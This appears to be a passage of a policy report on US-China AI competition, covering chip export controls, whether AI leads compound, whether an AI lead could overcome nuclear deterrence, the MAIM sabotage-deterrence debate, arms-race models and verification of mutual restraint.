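A government can also try to preserve its lead by slowing its rival down. This works even without recursive self-improvement. Suppose two countries start level, and the leader's models double in ability every six months while the rival's double every eight. The rival is six months behind after two years and 12 months behind after four.

Restricting a rival's access to chips is the main way to preserve a lead in AI. The Syrian state news agency SANA reported that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2026 report found China still could not overcome several bottlenecks, including the most advanced processors, memory and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States dominate different stages of production, so export controls depend on allies.

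For several years, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule against this that took effect three days later.

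Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in one of about 20 other restricted places, more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance". That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A leading developer uses far more than that to train a model. Chips already installed can come under the rule if a data centre starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

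Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a company has someone else train a model and then supply it to a Chinese firm. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

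It is too early to know how well this will work. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so as written it might allow a Chinese company to rent 700 chips from each of 20 unconnected sites. The company would struggle to train one very large model that way but could run many separate experiments. SANA also cites Reuters investigations into Chinese buyers who used front companies to obtain banned chips.

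A court might also object to the rule, because the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules and had asked Congress for a law to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department said the rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests the government was divided over it.

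Controls might matter more if AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, once algorithms are good enough, ability grows with the square of the computing power used for training. A country with four times its rival's computing power would then level off at 16 times its rival's ability, even if the rival had stolen every algorithm. A lead that would otherwise be temporary would last as long as the difference in chips remained.

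Power supply mostly favours China. Arbel and Tokson expect electricity and industrial capacity to become the final limits on AI, but they overstate their case by claiming that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. Aschenbrenner estimates that this took China about a decade. America's difficulty is partly political. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. This opposition offsets some of the advantage the United States gains from controlling chips.

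### What would tell fast erosion from compounding

Arbel and Tokson expect any lead to fade quickly. They argue that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that each equal gain in ability takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last. Even if AI began to improve itself, they think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems did the same, unless growth was exponential.

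Exponential growth only keeps the ratio between the two sides' capabilities fixed, so their condition is about right for a lead to last but slightly too weak for it to widen. Their answer also assumes that the rival will be free to enter the cycle, which a leader about to become seven times as capable might prevent.

Some people think a small head start in AI could compound into a large one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say this is one way the United States could acquire powerful AI well before anyone else. They do not claim it will happen, and they note that foreign governments might expect to catch up later. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill could produce large differences in power. Neither paper gives an example of this happening in AI.

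China's lag behind the United States is an imperfect test of the two views. If it grew from seven months to 15, the cause might be AI improving itself or the new chip rules. Comparing American companies is a better test, because export controls do not stop them from buying chips. Arbel and Tokson observe that these companies change places at the top of the rankings almost every month. If self-improvement compounds, one company should start to pull away from competitors with similar numbers of chips, and the changes of place should stop. A company could conceal its lead by hiding its best models, so outsiders would need access to unreleased models to detect it.

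Another test is how long China takes to match the jump in hacking ability that American models made in April 2026. Distillation should help Chinese developers less with this ability, because the American models refuse many of the relevant requests. A match within about nine months would support Arbel and Tokson. A gap that remained after two years would count against the claim that leads fade quickly, though a shortage of chips could be the reason for it.

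Developers could also measure the feedback directly by randomly assigning research teams either a new model or the previous one and comparing how much they achieve. A gain well above 15 percent per point on Epoch's index, repeated over several generations, would be strong evidence that acceleration had become self-sustaining. Ord would also measure how long each round of improvement takes, and he suggests that governments require laboratories to report it. No measurements could prove that the acceleration would continue, because the next round might hit a limit that earlier rounds had not reached.

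## Whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

If the United States briefly became seven times as capable as China in AI, it would still face a country with more than 600 nuclear warheads, by most outside estimates. The main obstacle would be China's second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike). To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the United States would have to remove that capability, or at least reduce the expected damage to a level its government would accept. That level is probably very low. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do it.

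Suppose a rival can deliver 100 warheads. An attacker that destroys or intercepts 95 percent of them leaves five, which could destroy five cities. If each warhead independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that none does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of no hits, the attacker would have to stop each warhead with 99.9 percent reliability.

### Four ways round a second strike

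Missile submarines survive because they are hard to find in the ocean. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes faint traces that advanced AI might detect, such as changes in water temperature and the swirls a hull leaves in its wake. But the attacker also needs a weapon near every submarine and has to sink them all at almost the same moment, before any crew can fire. The defender can also send out underwater drones that imitate submarines. If five submarines hide among 45 convincing drones, the attacker must track and destroy 50 targets.

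Submarines could also move to lakes, out of reach of enemy ships. One suggestion is Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China. But Lake Qinghai averages only about 20 metres deep, so it would hide a large submarine poorly. The attacker would also need a long time to prepare. Even in OpenAI's example of research running ten times as fast, the breakthrough in detection comes in the 2030s, and the attacker would then have to build the sensors and spread them across whole oceans.

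China and Russia also carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. Radar satellites can see through cloud, and AI could pick out the launchers from millions of images, but a launcher can drive away after a satellite finds it:

area to search = π × (speed × delay)²

A truck carrying a missile launcher at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres after the 30 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. If the delay were three minutes, the area would be about 28 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to track each launcher until the weapon lands, or attack from much closer. A satellite in low orbit loses sight of a given place within about ten minutes, so watching it constantly would take many dozens of satellites.

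Tracking mobile missile launchers by satellite is probably the approach that needs the least new science, and a rich country could launch the satellites within several years. The defender could respond with tunnels, jamming and fake launchers, which both sides in Ukraine already use to draw fire. AI could also help the defender slip false images into the attacker's satellite feeds. A commander who chose the launchers' routes by tossing a coin would make them impossible to predict, because no AI can forecast a toss it can't observe.

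Missile defence would deal with the warheads that survive. If *k* is the chance that one interceptor hits its target and *n* is the number fired at each warhead, then

warheads that get through = warheads fired × (1 − *k*)^*n*

If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, firing two at each of 100 warheads lets four through on average, and firing four at each lets through 0.16. This seems to support Aschenbrenner's hope that robot factories could solve the problem by building enough interceptors, but only if interceptors miss independently of one another. A decoy that fools the radar would draw all four to the wrong object. If every warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, firing four interceptors at each object would take 4,400, which is 100 times as many as the United States had for this purpose in 2025.

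A rival would probably see a missile defence programme of that size years before it was ready. In response, the rival could build missiles that change course unpredictably or stop relying on missiles. Concern about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A rival could even smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

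The fourth route is to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the forces. It requires far less hardware than the others and could work within minutes of a command, so it best suits a lead of a few months. But the American command network alone has more than 250 systems, and a rival can disconnect the vital ones from outside networks, print its codes on paper and program its missiles before launch. The damage might also be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. A successful attack could also set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

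Apparently no one has published an estimate of the full cost of any of these routes. They would also have to work together on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real enemy. If such an operation had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all succeeded would be 37 percent. An AI might give the attacker's leaders a higher estimate, but they would have no way to test it.

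### Fearon's case and the reply to it

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon concludes that even superintelligence is unlikely to let a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the American economy ten times as large, North Korea could still retaliate.

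Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its strength. AI might greatly improve a state's conventional forces without changing how much it cares about the outcome.

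He accepts that if AI made today's nuclear forces easier to find, governments would have to adapt, and that some of the changes could be costly and dangerous. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders. But he thinks policy discussion becomes pointless if people may imagine AI having any power that physics allows. The only sensible course would then be to destroy AI projects everywhere, since no one could trust even their own government with such powers.

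Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to be certain that deterrence will survive, because Fearon's arithmetic of countermeasures covers only the methods people have thought of.

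But the reply does little to support using superintelligence for a first strike, because doubt about the limits of AI is a much better reason to fear a rival's lead than to rely on one's own. A president who orders a first strike needs to be almost sure that it will work, and not knowing what the technology can do gives no basis for that confidence. The other side needs much less certainty to be frightened, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to act if they saw even a 10 percent chance that their weapons would become useless.

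### Conventional war

A country could try to use its lead in a war that stays below the nuclear threshold, for example over Taiwan. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the Perry World House research centre, Weisiger (2025) argues that the first country to have AGI would gain less from it than people expect. One reason is that opponents in war try to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random will lose only a third of the games, even to a perfect intelligence. Intelligence helps much more in war than in rock-paper-scissors, but some of the uncertainty remains. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have led to disaster if French and British generals had recognised it sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

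Troops who spread out, take cover and give up ground to gain time are difficult to break through, however quickly the attacker thinks. Both sides in Ukraine have defended against drones with jamming and simple nets. An army that used AGI would also lose many drones and vehicles, so its advantage would depend on how fast it could replace them. Fearon thinks AI would probably help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Widespread hacking might also discourage attacks, since commanders could not be sure their own systems would work.

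Weisiger accepts that the gap would be large against an army unprepared for modern war, as Iraq's was, and that AGI would bring real gains even against a good army. His argument works best for an AI that makes better use of weapons much like today's. It is less convincing for the far more advanced weapons that Aschenbrenner expects AI to invent, where the time needed to field them matters more than the limits of clever tactics.

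Battlefield victory may not be enough either. The United States defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks but could not impose the political systems it wanted, and this was not for lack of military power. Weisiger suspects that people under occupation would dismiss even honest messages as AI propaganda, which could harden their resistance.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union could not retaliate against American cities. This was a stronger position than an AI lead would give the United States against China today, yet it won few concessions. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes attended a conference in London, hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb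 in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement.

Stalin went on to tighten his control of Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. They also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and kept working on their own bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly may still have made Stalin more cautious. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to Britain. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. The Soviet Union also withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946 under American and British pressure. Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced these decisions, and the success of the airlift is enough to explain much of the outcome in Berlin.

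The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had very few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. The Soviet army, meanwhile, could have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army from advancing.

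Truman was also unwilling to start an atomic war over Prague or Warsaw, and Stalin could guess as much, so the threat of one had little value. Weisiger similarly doubts that a future nuclear monopoly, even a reliable one, would settle everyday disputes in its holder's favour, because nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons.

The American nuclear monopoly is only a partial test, because the United States never issued an ultimatum backed by the bomb. A more ruthless government might have gained more, at least once it had a few hundred bombs. Superintelligence might also let the leading country build up its forces much faster than America built bombs in the 1940s. Still, the history is evidence against the assumption that being the only country with a new weapon is enough to dominate the others.

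### The more decisive the lead, the greater the temptation to attack

In the 1940s the Soviet Union had no means of destroying the American bomb programme. China could at least try to sabotage American data centres, and its reason for trying grows with the size of the lead it expects. A coldly calculating government would launch a preventive attack if

chance the attack works × chance of being dominated without it × loss if dominated > cost of attacking

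Suppose a government expects 100 units of harm if a rival dominates it, and 30 units, including retaliation, if it attacks to prevent that. If the attack has a 50 percent chance of working, it makes sense once the government thinks its chance of being dominated is above 60 percent. If the attack has only a 20 percent chance of working, it never makes sense, because even a government certain of being dominated would avoid only 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of expected harm. American promises of permanent superiority raise a rival government's estimate of its chance of being dominated, whether or not the technology could deliver that superiority.

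Katzke and Futerman call this problem "the Manhattan Trap". The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China should regard an American project as a threat to its survival. It might then risk a limited attack, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would not escalate.

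They see three ways to avoid this danger, none of them satisfactory. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that America had no time to spare for safety. If China could steal the research, America would lose its lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack. Moving everything to one secure site makes theft harder but gives an attacker a single target.

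The argument is a serious problem for the breakthrough case, but it treats awareness as all or nothing. A government that saw a 10 percent chance of being dominated might well start its own programme, but in the example above it would need to see more than a 60 percent chance before it attacked. Between those figures, two countries could race for years without either having reason to start a war. That would change only if the fear grew much stronger and an attack looked likely to work.

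Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined preventive attack in a 2025 working paper for RAND. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of published views on how likely such an attack is. The historical record partly supports that position. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union threatened Chinese nuclear sites in 1969 but did not strike them. No nuclear-armed state has yet bombed another's homeland to stop it from growing stronger, but none has yet believed that a rival was months away from making its own nuclear weapons useless.

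### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a strategy that starts from the temptation to attack a rival's AI project. They expect that if one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with covert operations that spoil a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. If every government knows this, none should make the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

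Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) disagreed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat to attack a rival's AI sites is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, and a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the attack. Each side would study the other with growing suspicion, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

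Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could wait, confident that it could still retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) discusses how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. A laboratory whose AI has begun to improve itself may leave no trace like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks this period of uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would end sooner. That would help only if competitors were willing to be open with each other.

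*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, so governments should work to make them less dangerous. This is reasonable if one state could suddenly pull far ahead. Mazarr, however, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would leave no single moment worth fighting over.

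MAIM would at least slow both sides down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see that as an advantage, though they expect deterrence to delay advanced AI without stopping it permanently. They also point out that if developers learned over time to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the arrangement would become much more dangerous.

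Mazarr prefers to make attacks fail. He proposes spreading out and protecting data centres, keeping American AI from falling far behind, and having both countries promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons over an all-out race. In the formula above, such measures lower the chance that an attack works. If that chance fell from a half to a quarter, attacking would not make sense even for a government certain of being dominated, because 0.25 × 100 is less than 30.

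The United States could also promise not to use its AI to threaten China's survival. Patell and Guest explain that Chinese leaders might not believe this promise, because a country that gained overwhelming power would have little to lose by breaking its word, and a later president might have different intentions. But the promise would not have to be fully convincing. If China put its chance of being dominated at 65 percent and an attack would work half the time, a promise that lowered China's estimate to 55 percent would be enough to remove the reason to attack.

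## Whether the rival is racing, and whether racing provokes it

China is putting AI into its armed forces, and it wants its companies to lead the world market. There is much less evidence that it is making an all-out effort to build superintelligence. Only a Chinese drive for superintelligence would support the breakthrough argument, while Chinese armed forces that learned to use AI quickly would support the adoption argument. Commercial success alone supports neither argument, though it gives China money, data and engineers that its armed forces can use.

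### What China is trying to do

In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies wrote that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. China had publicly stated a similar ambition in July 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But a country could become the top AI power by having the best robots or selling the most software, so the target is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

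Chinese policy since then has mostly been about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to push adoption of AI agents and smart devices past 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Some companies want more. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. But that is a company's ambition, not a state programme, and Rendall and colleagues do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race.

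Two other facts fit their view. Chinese developers let anyone download most of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected the next model to bring world domination. China has also been slow to buy the chips it is allowed to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 because China was developing its own chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A government in a hurry would probably have bought all it could get, so China seems to prefer eventual independence from foreign chips to faster progress now. However, Bessent had reason to play down the sales, and Chinese companies could also get chips by renting them abroad or smuggling them.

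Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a race to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources, relies largely on what China says and does in public. That is limited evidence about a programme that might well be secret. Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent suspicion that China is racing to superintelligence. If it were, outsiders might still have a 40 percent chance of seeing as little as they do now. If it were not, they might have a 90 percent chance. The suspicion should then fall to

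0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16 percent

That is about half the original figure but still too high to ignore. China could also change its mind. If its leading companies all stopped publishing their models while the state bought every chip it could and gathered them at a few guarded sites, the suspicion should rise sharply.

The evidence on military AI is much stronger. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, released on 18 November, found that Chinese exercises that year had included crewed and uncrewed systems working together, AI that recognised targets and divided them among weapons, and software to help commanders decide. SANA, which summarised the findings, also lists equipment China displayed in 2026, such as the Atlas drone swarm and the Jiutian, a large aircraft that releases small drones and coordinates them. The Commission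 cited an April study of Chinese procurement documents by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's advanced chips for military AI.

The Pentagon reached a similar conclusion in its December 2025 report on China. It wrote that language models could help the PLA with cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns, and that the PLA was using "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing on civilian industry and universities, to gain access to commercial breakthroughs (DefenseScoop, 2025). Procurement documents are the strongest part of this evidence, because an army gains little by publishing tenders for things it does not want. Displays and exercises are weaker evidence, since armed forces stage them partly to impress. China's interest in military AI is not in serious dispute, though there is doubt about how well its troops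 can use it.

China's commercial aims are also fairly clear. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China gives models away as a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries depend on them, and that it has begun to charge for some of its offerings. The committee compared this with the spread of cheap Huawei telephone equipment. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a further advantage. Factories that use open models produce data about real machines, which Chinese companies can use to improve their AI without the most advanced chips. An American laboratory would not win this commercial contest by reaching superintelligence first, and an American lead in chips may not win it either.

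Both bodies exist partly to look for threats, and the House committee wants Congress to support American competitors. Still, the pattern they describe looks more like industrial policy than a rush towards a single invention.

### What the spending figures show

In 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* adds that China took the lead in 2022, by the consultancy's count. Jackie Deal, the firm's founder, said China had been "building up as if war could come any day".

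The comparison depends on how one converts yuan to dollars. A shell that costs 7,000 yuan in China costs $1,000 at an exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar. If an identical shell costs $2,000 in America, purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices, values the Chinese one at $2,000. This makes sense for shells, but the usual adjustments reflect prices across the whole economy, including rents and haircuts, so they may overstate what China gets for its money when it buys something as difficult to make as a jet engine. Lowering the Chinese figure by 4 percent would remove the claimed lead.

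Other scholars have accused Deal and researchers who use similar methods of inflating Chinese spending. CBS News quotes Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, on "threat inflation", but he wrote in 2022 and could not have been judging this estimate. Deal has worked under contract for the Pentagon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which counts all military spending at market exchange rates, puts 2025 spending at $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China. China could still be buying more equipment than the United States, because American forces spend heavily on pay, maintenance and operations around the world.

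None of these figures is for AI, so China's defence budget is little help in judging whether it is racing in AI. The best-known estimate of PLA spending on AI, more than $1.6 billion a year, comes from contracts signed in 2020. CBS News also cites a Stanford estimate that Chinese government funds put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year across companies of every kind, and the estimate doesn't show how much went to military work or to research on superintelligence.

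Politicians use such numbers anyway. In the week the study came out, Trump wrote that China was spending over $4 trillion on its military, about 12 times SIPRI's figure, and urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for the US military. That would be 57 percent more than SIPRI counted for the United States in 2025, and Chinese planners would notice the increase.

### When each side reacts to the other

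Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wrote down the standard model of how two states drive each other to arm. He published it in 1939. If *x* is one side's level of arms and *y* is its rival's, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Each line gives the speed at which one side builds up. The number *k* is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, *a* is how much the cost of its existing arms holds it back, and *g* is its grievance, meaning the hostility or ambition that would make it arm even if the rival had nothing. Richardson allowed the two sides to have different numbers, but the symmetric case is easier to follow. Arms stop growing when both lines equal zero, which happens at

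*x* = *y* = *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*)

With *g* = 10, *a* = 2 and *k* = 1, each side settles at 10. If both become more nervous and *k* rises to 1.8, each settles at 50, even though neither wants anything new from the other. At *k* = 2 the build-up continues until something outside the model, such as bankruptcy or war, ends it.

The model also gives a rough answer to whether racing buys a lead. Suppose one side alone decides to try harder, and its *g* goes from 10 to 13. When *k* is 1, its own arms rise from 10 to 12 and its rival's from 10 to 11. When *k* is 1.8, its own rise from 50 to 57.9 and its rival's from 50 to 57.1. The lead is about one unit in the first case and slightly less in the second, although the two sides together added five times as many arms to produce it. In general

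rival's increase ÷ own increase = *k* ÷ *a*

so a rival that reacts strongly cancels most of the effort.

Goodwill can work in the same way as fear. If *g* is −10 because the two states are friendly, *a* is 2 and *k* is 3, then two equally armed states will race without limit if they start above 10 and disarm completely if they start below it. The outcome depends on where they start, much as the outcome of a stag hunt depends on what each side expects.

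Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases fitted his equations very closely. But there were only four increases, and four points could easily fall near a straight line by chance. Later attempts to fit American and Soviet budgets had mixed results. Several researchers found that a country's spending last year predicted its spending this year better than anything its rival did, which would make *k* small. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, gave Congress an extreme version of this view in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

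There seems to be no estimate of *k* for AI. Chinese officers do watch American progress, including that of private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that is typical, an American company's product launch could provoke a reaction even if the American government spent nothing. American chip controls probably also encouraged China to make its own chips, though China was already trying to do so.

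### Arms races and wars since 1816

Richardson's model describes how each side's arms lead the other to build more, but it leaves open whether the result is war. Political scientists have tried to answer that question by counting cases. In "Arms Races and Escalation" (1979), Michael Wallace looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether the two sides had been racing beforehand. Paul Diehl repeated the study four years later with different rules and got a very different answer.

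| Study | Disputes after a race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82 percent) | 3 of 71 (4 percent) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25 percent) | 10 of 74 (14 percent) |

Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two countries' military spending, so one country's surge could produce a high score even if the other had hardly reacted. He also counted each pair of countries separately, so one large war could appear in his data several times. Diehl merged disputes that belonged to the same conflict and counted a race only if both sides had raised spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the previous three years. In his data, disputes that followed a race were still almost twice as likely to become wars, but there were only 12 such disputes, and the difference could be due to chance. He also stressed that 10 of his 13 wars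 had started without a race.

Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997 by applying both measures to the same disputes. She found that races made escalation more likely, and that some rivals who avoided war in one dispute were fighting each other within five years. Most of the exceptions came after 1945. In later work on disputes between major powers up to 1993, she allowed for other causes, such as quarrels over territory, and still found a link between races and escalation before the Second World War, but it largely disappeared afterwards. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but there are too few great powers, and too few wars between them since 1945, to be sure.

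Even the strong results do not show that races cause wars. Britain rearmed in the late 1930s because its leaders feared a war with Germany, and not rearming would hardly have made it safer. Hostility may also cause both the race and the war, in which case an arms treaty would leave the cause of the war in place. All three researchers also began with disputes, so a race that deterred a rival from starting a dispute would never have entered their data. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this last problem in 2005 by first identifying races between rival states and then looking at what followed. They still found more disputes and wars among the states that raced. Their result makes it hard to maintain that arms races usually keep the peace, but hostility could explain some of it.

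Applying these studies to AI takes some care because they measure whole military budgets, of which AI is a small part. SIPRI's earlier totals for 2024 were $997 billion for the United States and $314 billion for China, so over the following year American spending fell by about 4 percent and Chinese spending rose by 7 percent, before adjusting for inflation. That is not a mutual build-up by Diehl's standard, though a $1.5 trillion American budget would provide the American side of one. The historical record gives some reason to expect that an all-out race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, but much less reason to expect a nuclear-armed China to go to war because of the race.

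### How soon each side would notice cheating

If racing provokes a rival, restraint might calm it, but only if each side can tell that the other is holding back. Economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied this problem after Amodei called for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, imagine two AI companies that can each choose any speed from a complete stop to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research moves forward at a fixed fraction *s* of full speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can grow with the gap. Keeping pace with safety research is at least as good for both as racing for ever if

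risk from racing ≥ (1 − *s*) × (*α* − *β*)

where *α* is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If *s* is 0.5, *α* is 0.3 a year and *β* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent risk of disaster each year.

Companies may abandon restraint even when they would all be better off keeping it. When the risk is low enough, only racing is stable, because each company gains by abandoning restraint. In a middle range of risk, both racing and restraint are stable. When the risk is high, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. Faster safety research and more patient companies also favour restraint.

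Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but rival governments care more than companies do about being ahead. If they cared only about being ahead, *α* would equal *β* and the right-hand side would be zero. A race in which they stayed even would then gain them nothing, so both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race at any level of risk, though each would still be tempted to cheat.

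How tempting cheating is depends on how long it stays hidden. In another version of the model, a company's progress stays invisible to its rival until it releases a product. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheat can build before the other responds, and the harder restraint becomes to sustain. If both sides have agreed to move at a fraction *s* of full speed and one secretly goes flat out,

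cheat's lead = (1 − *s*) × delay before discovery

Suppose the two sides agree to develop AI at a quarter of full speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. It would be less than a month of normal progress ahead if inspectors noticed after one month, but nine months ahead if they took a year. Nine months is about as large as the biggest recent estimates of the American lead over China. An inspection system that catches every breach after 12 months might therefore be worse than one that catches most breaches within a few weeks.

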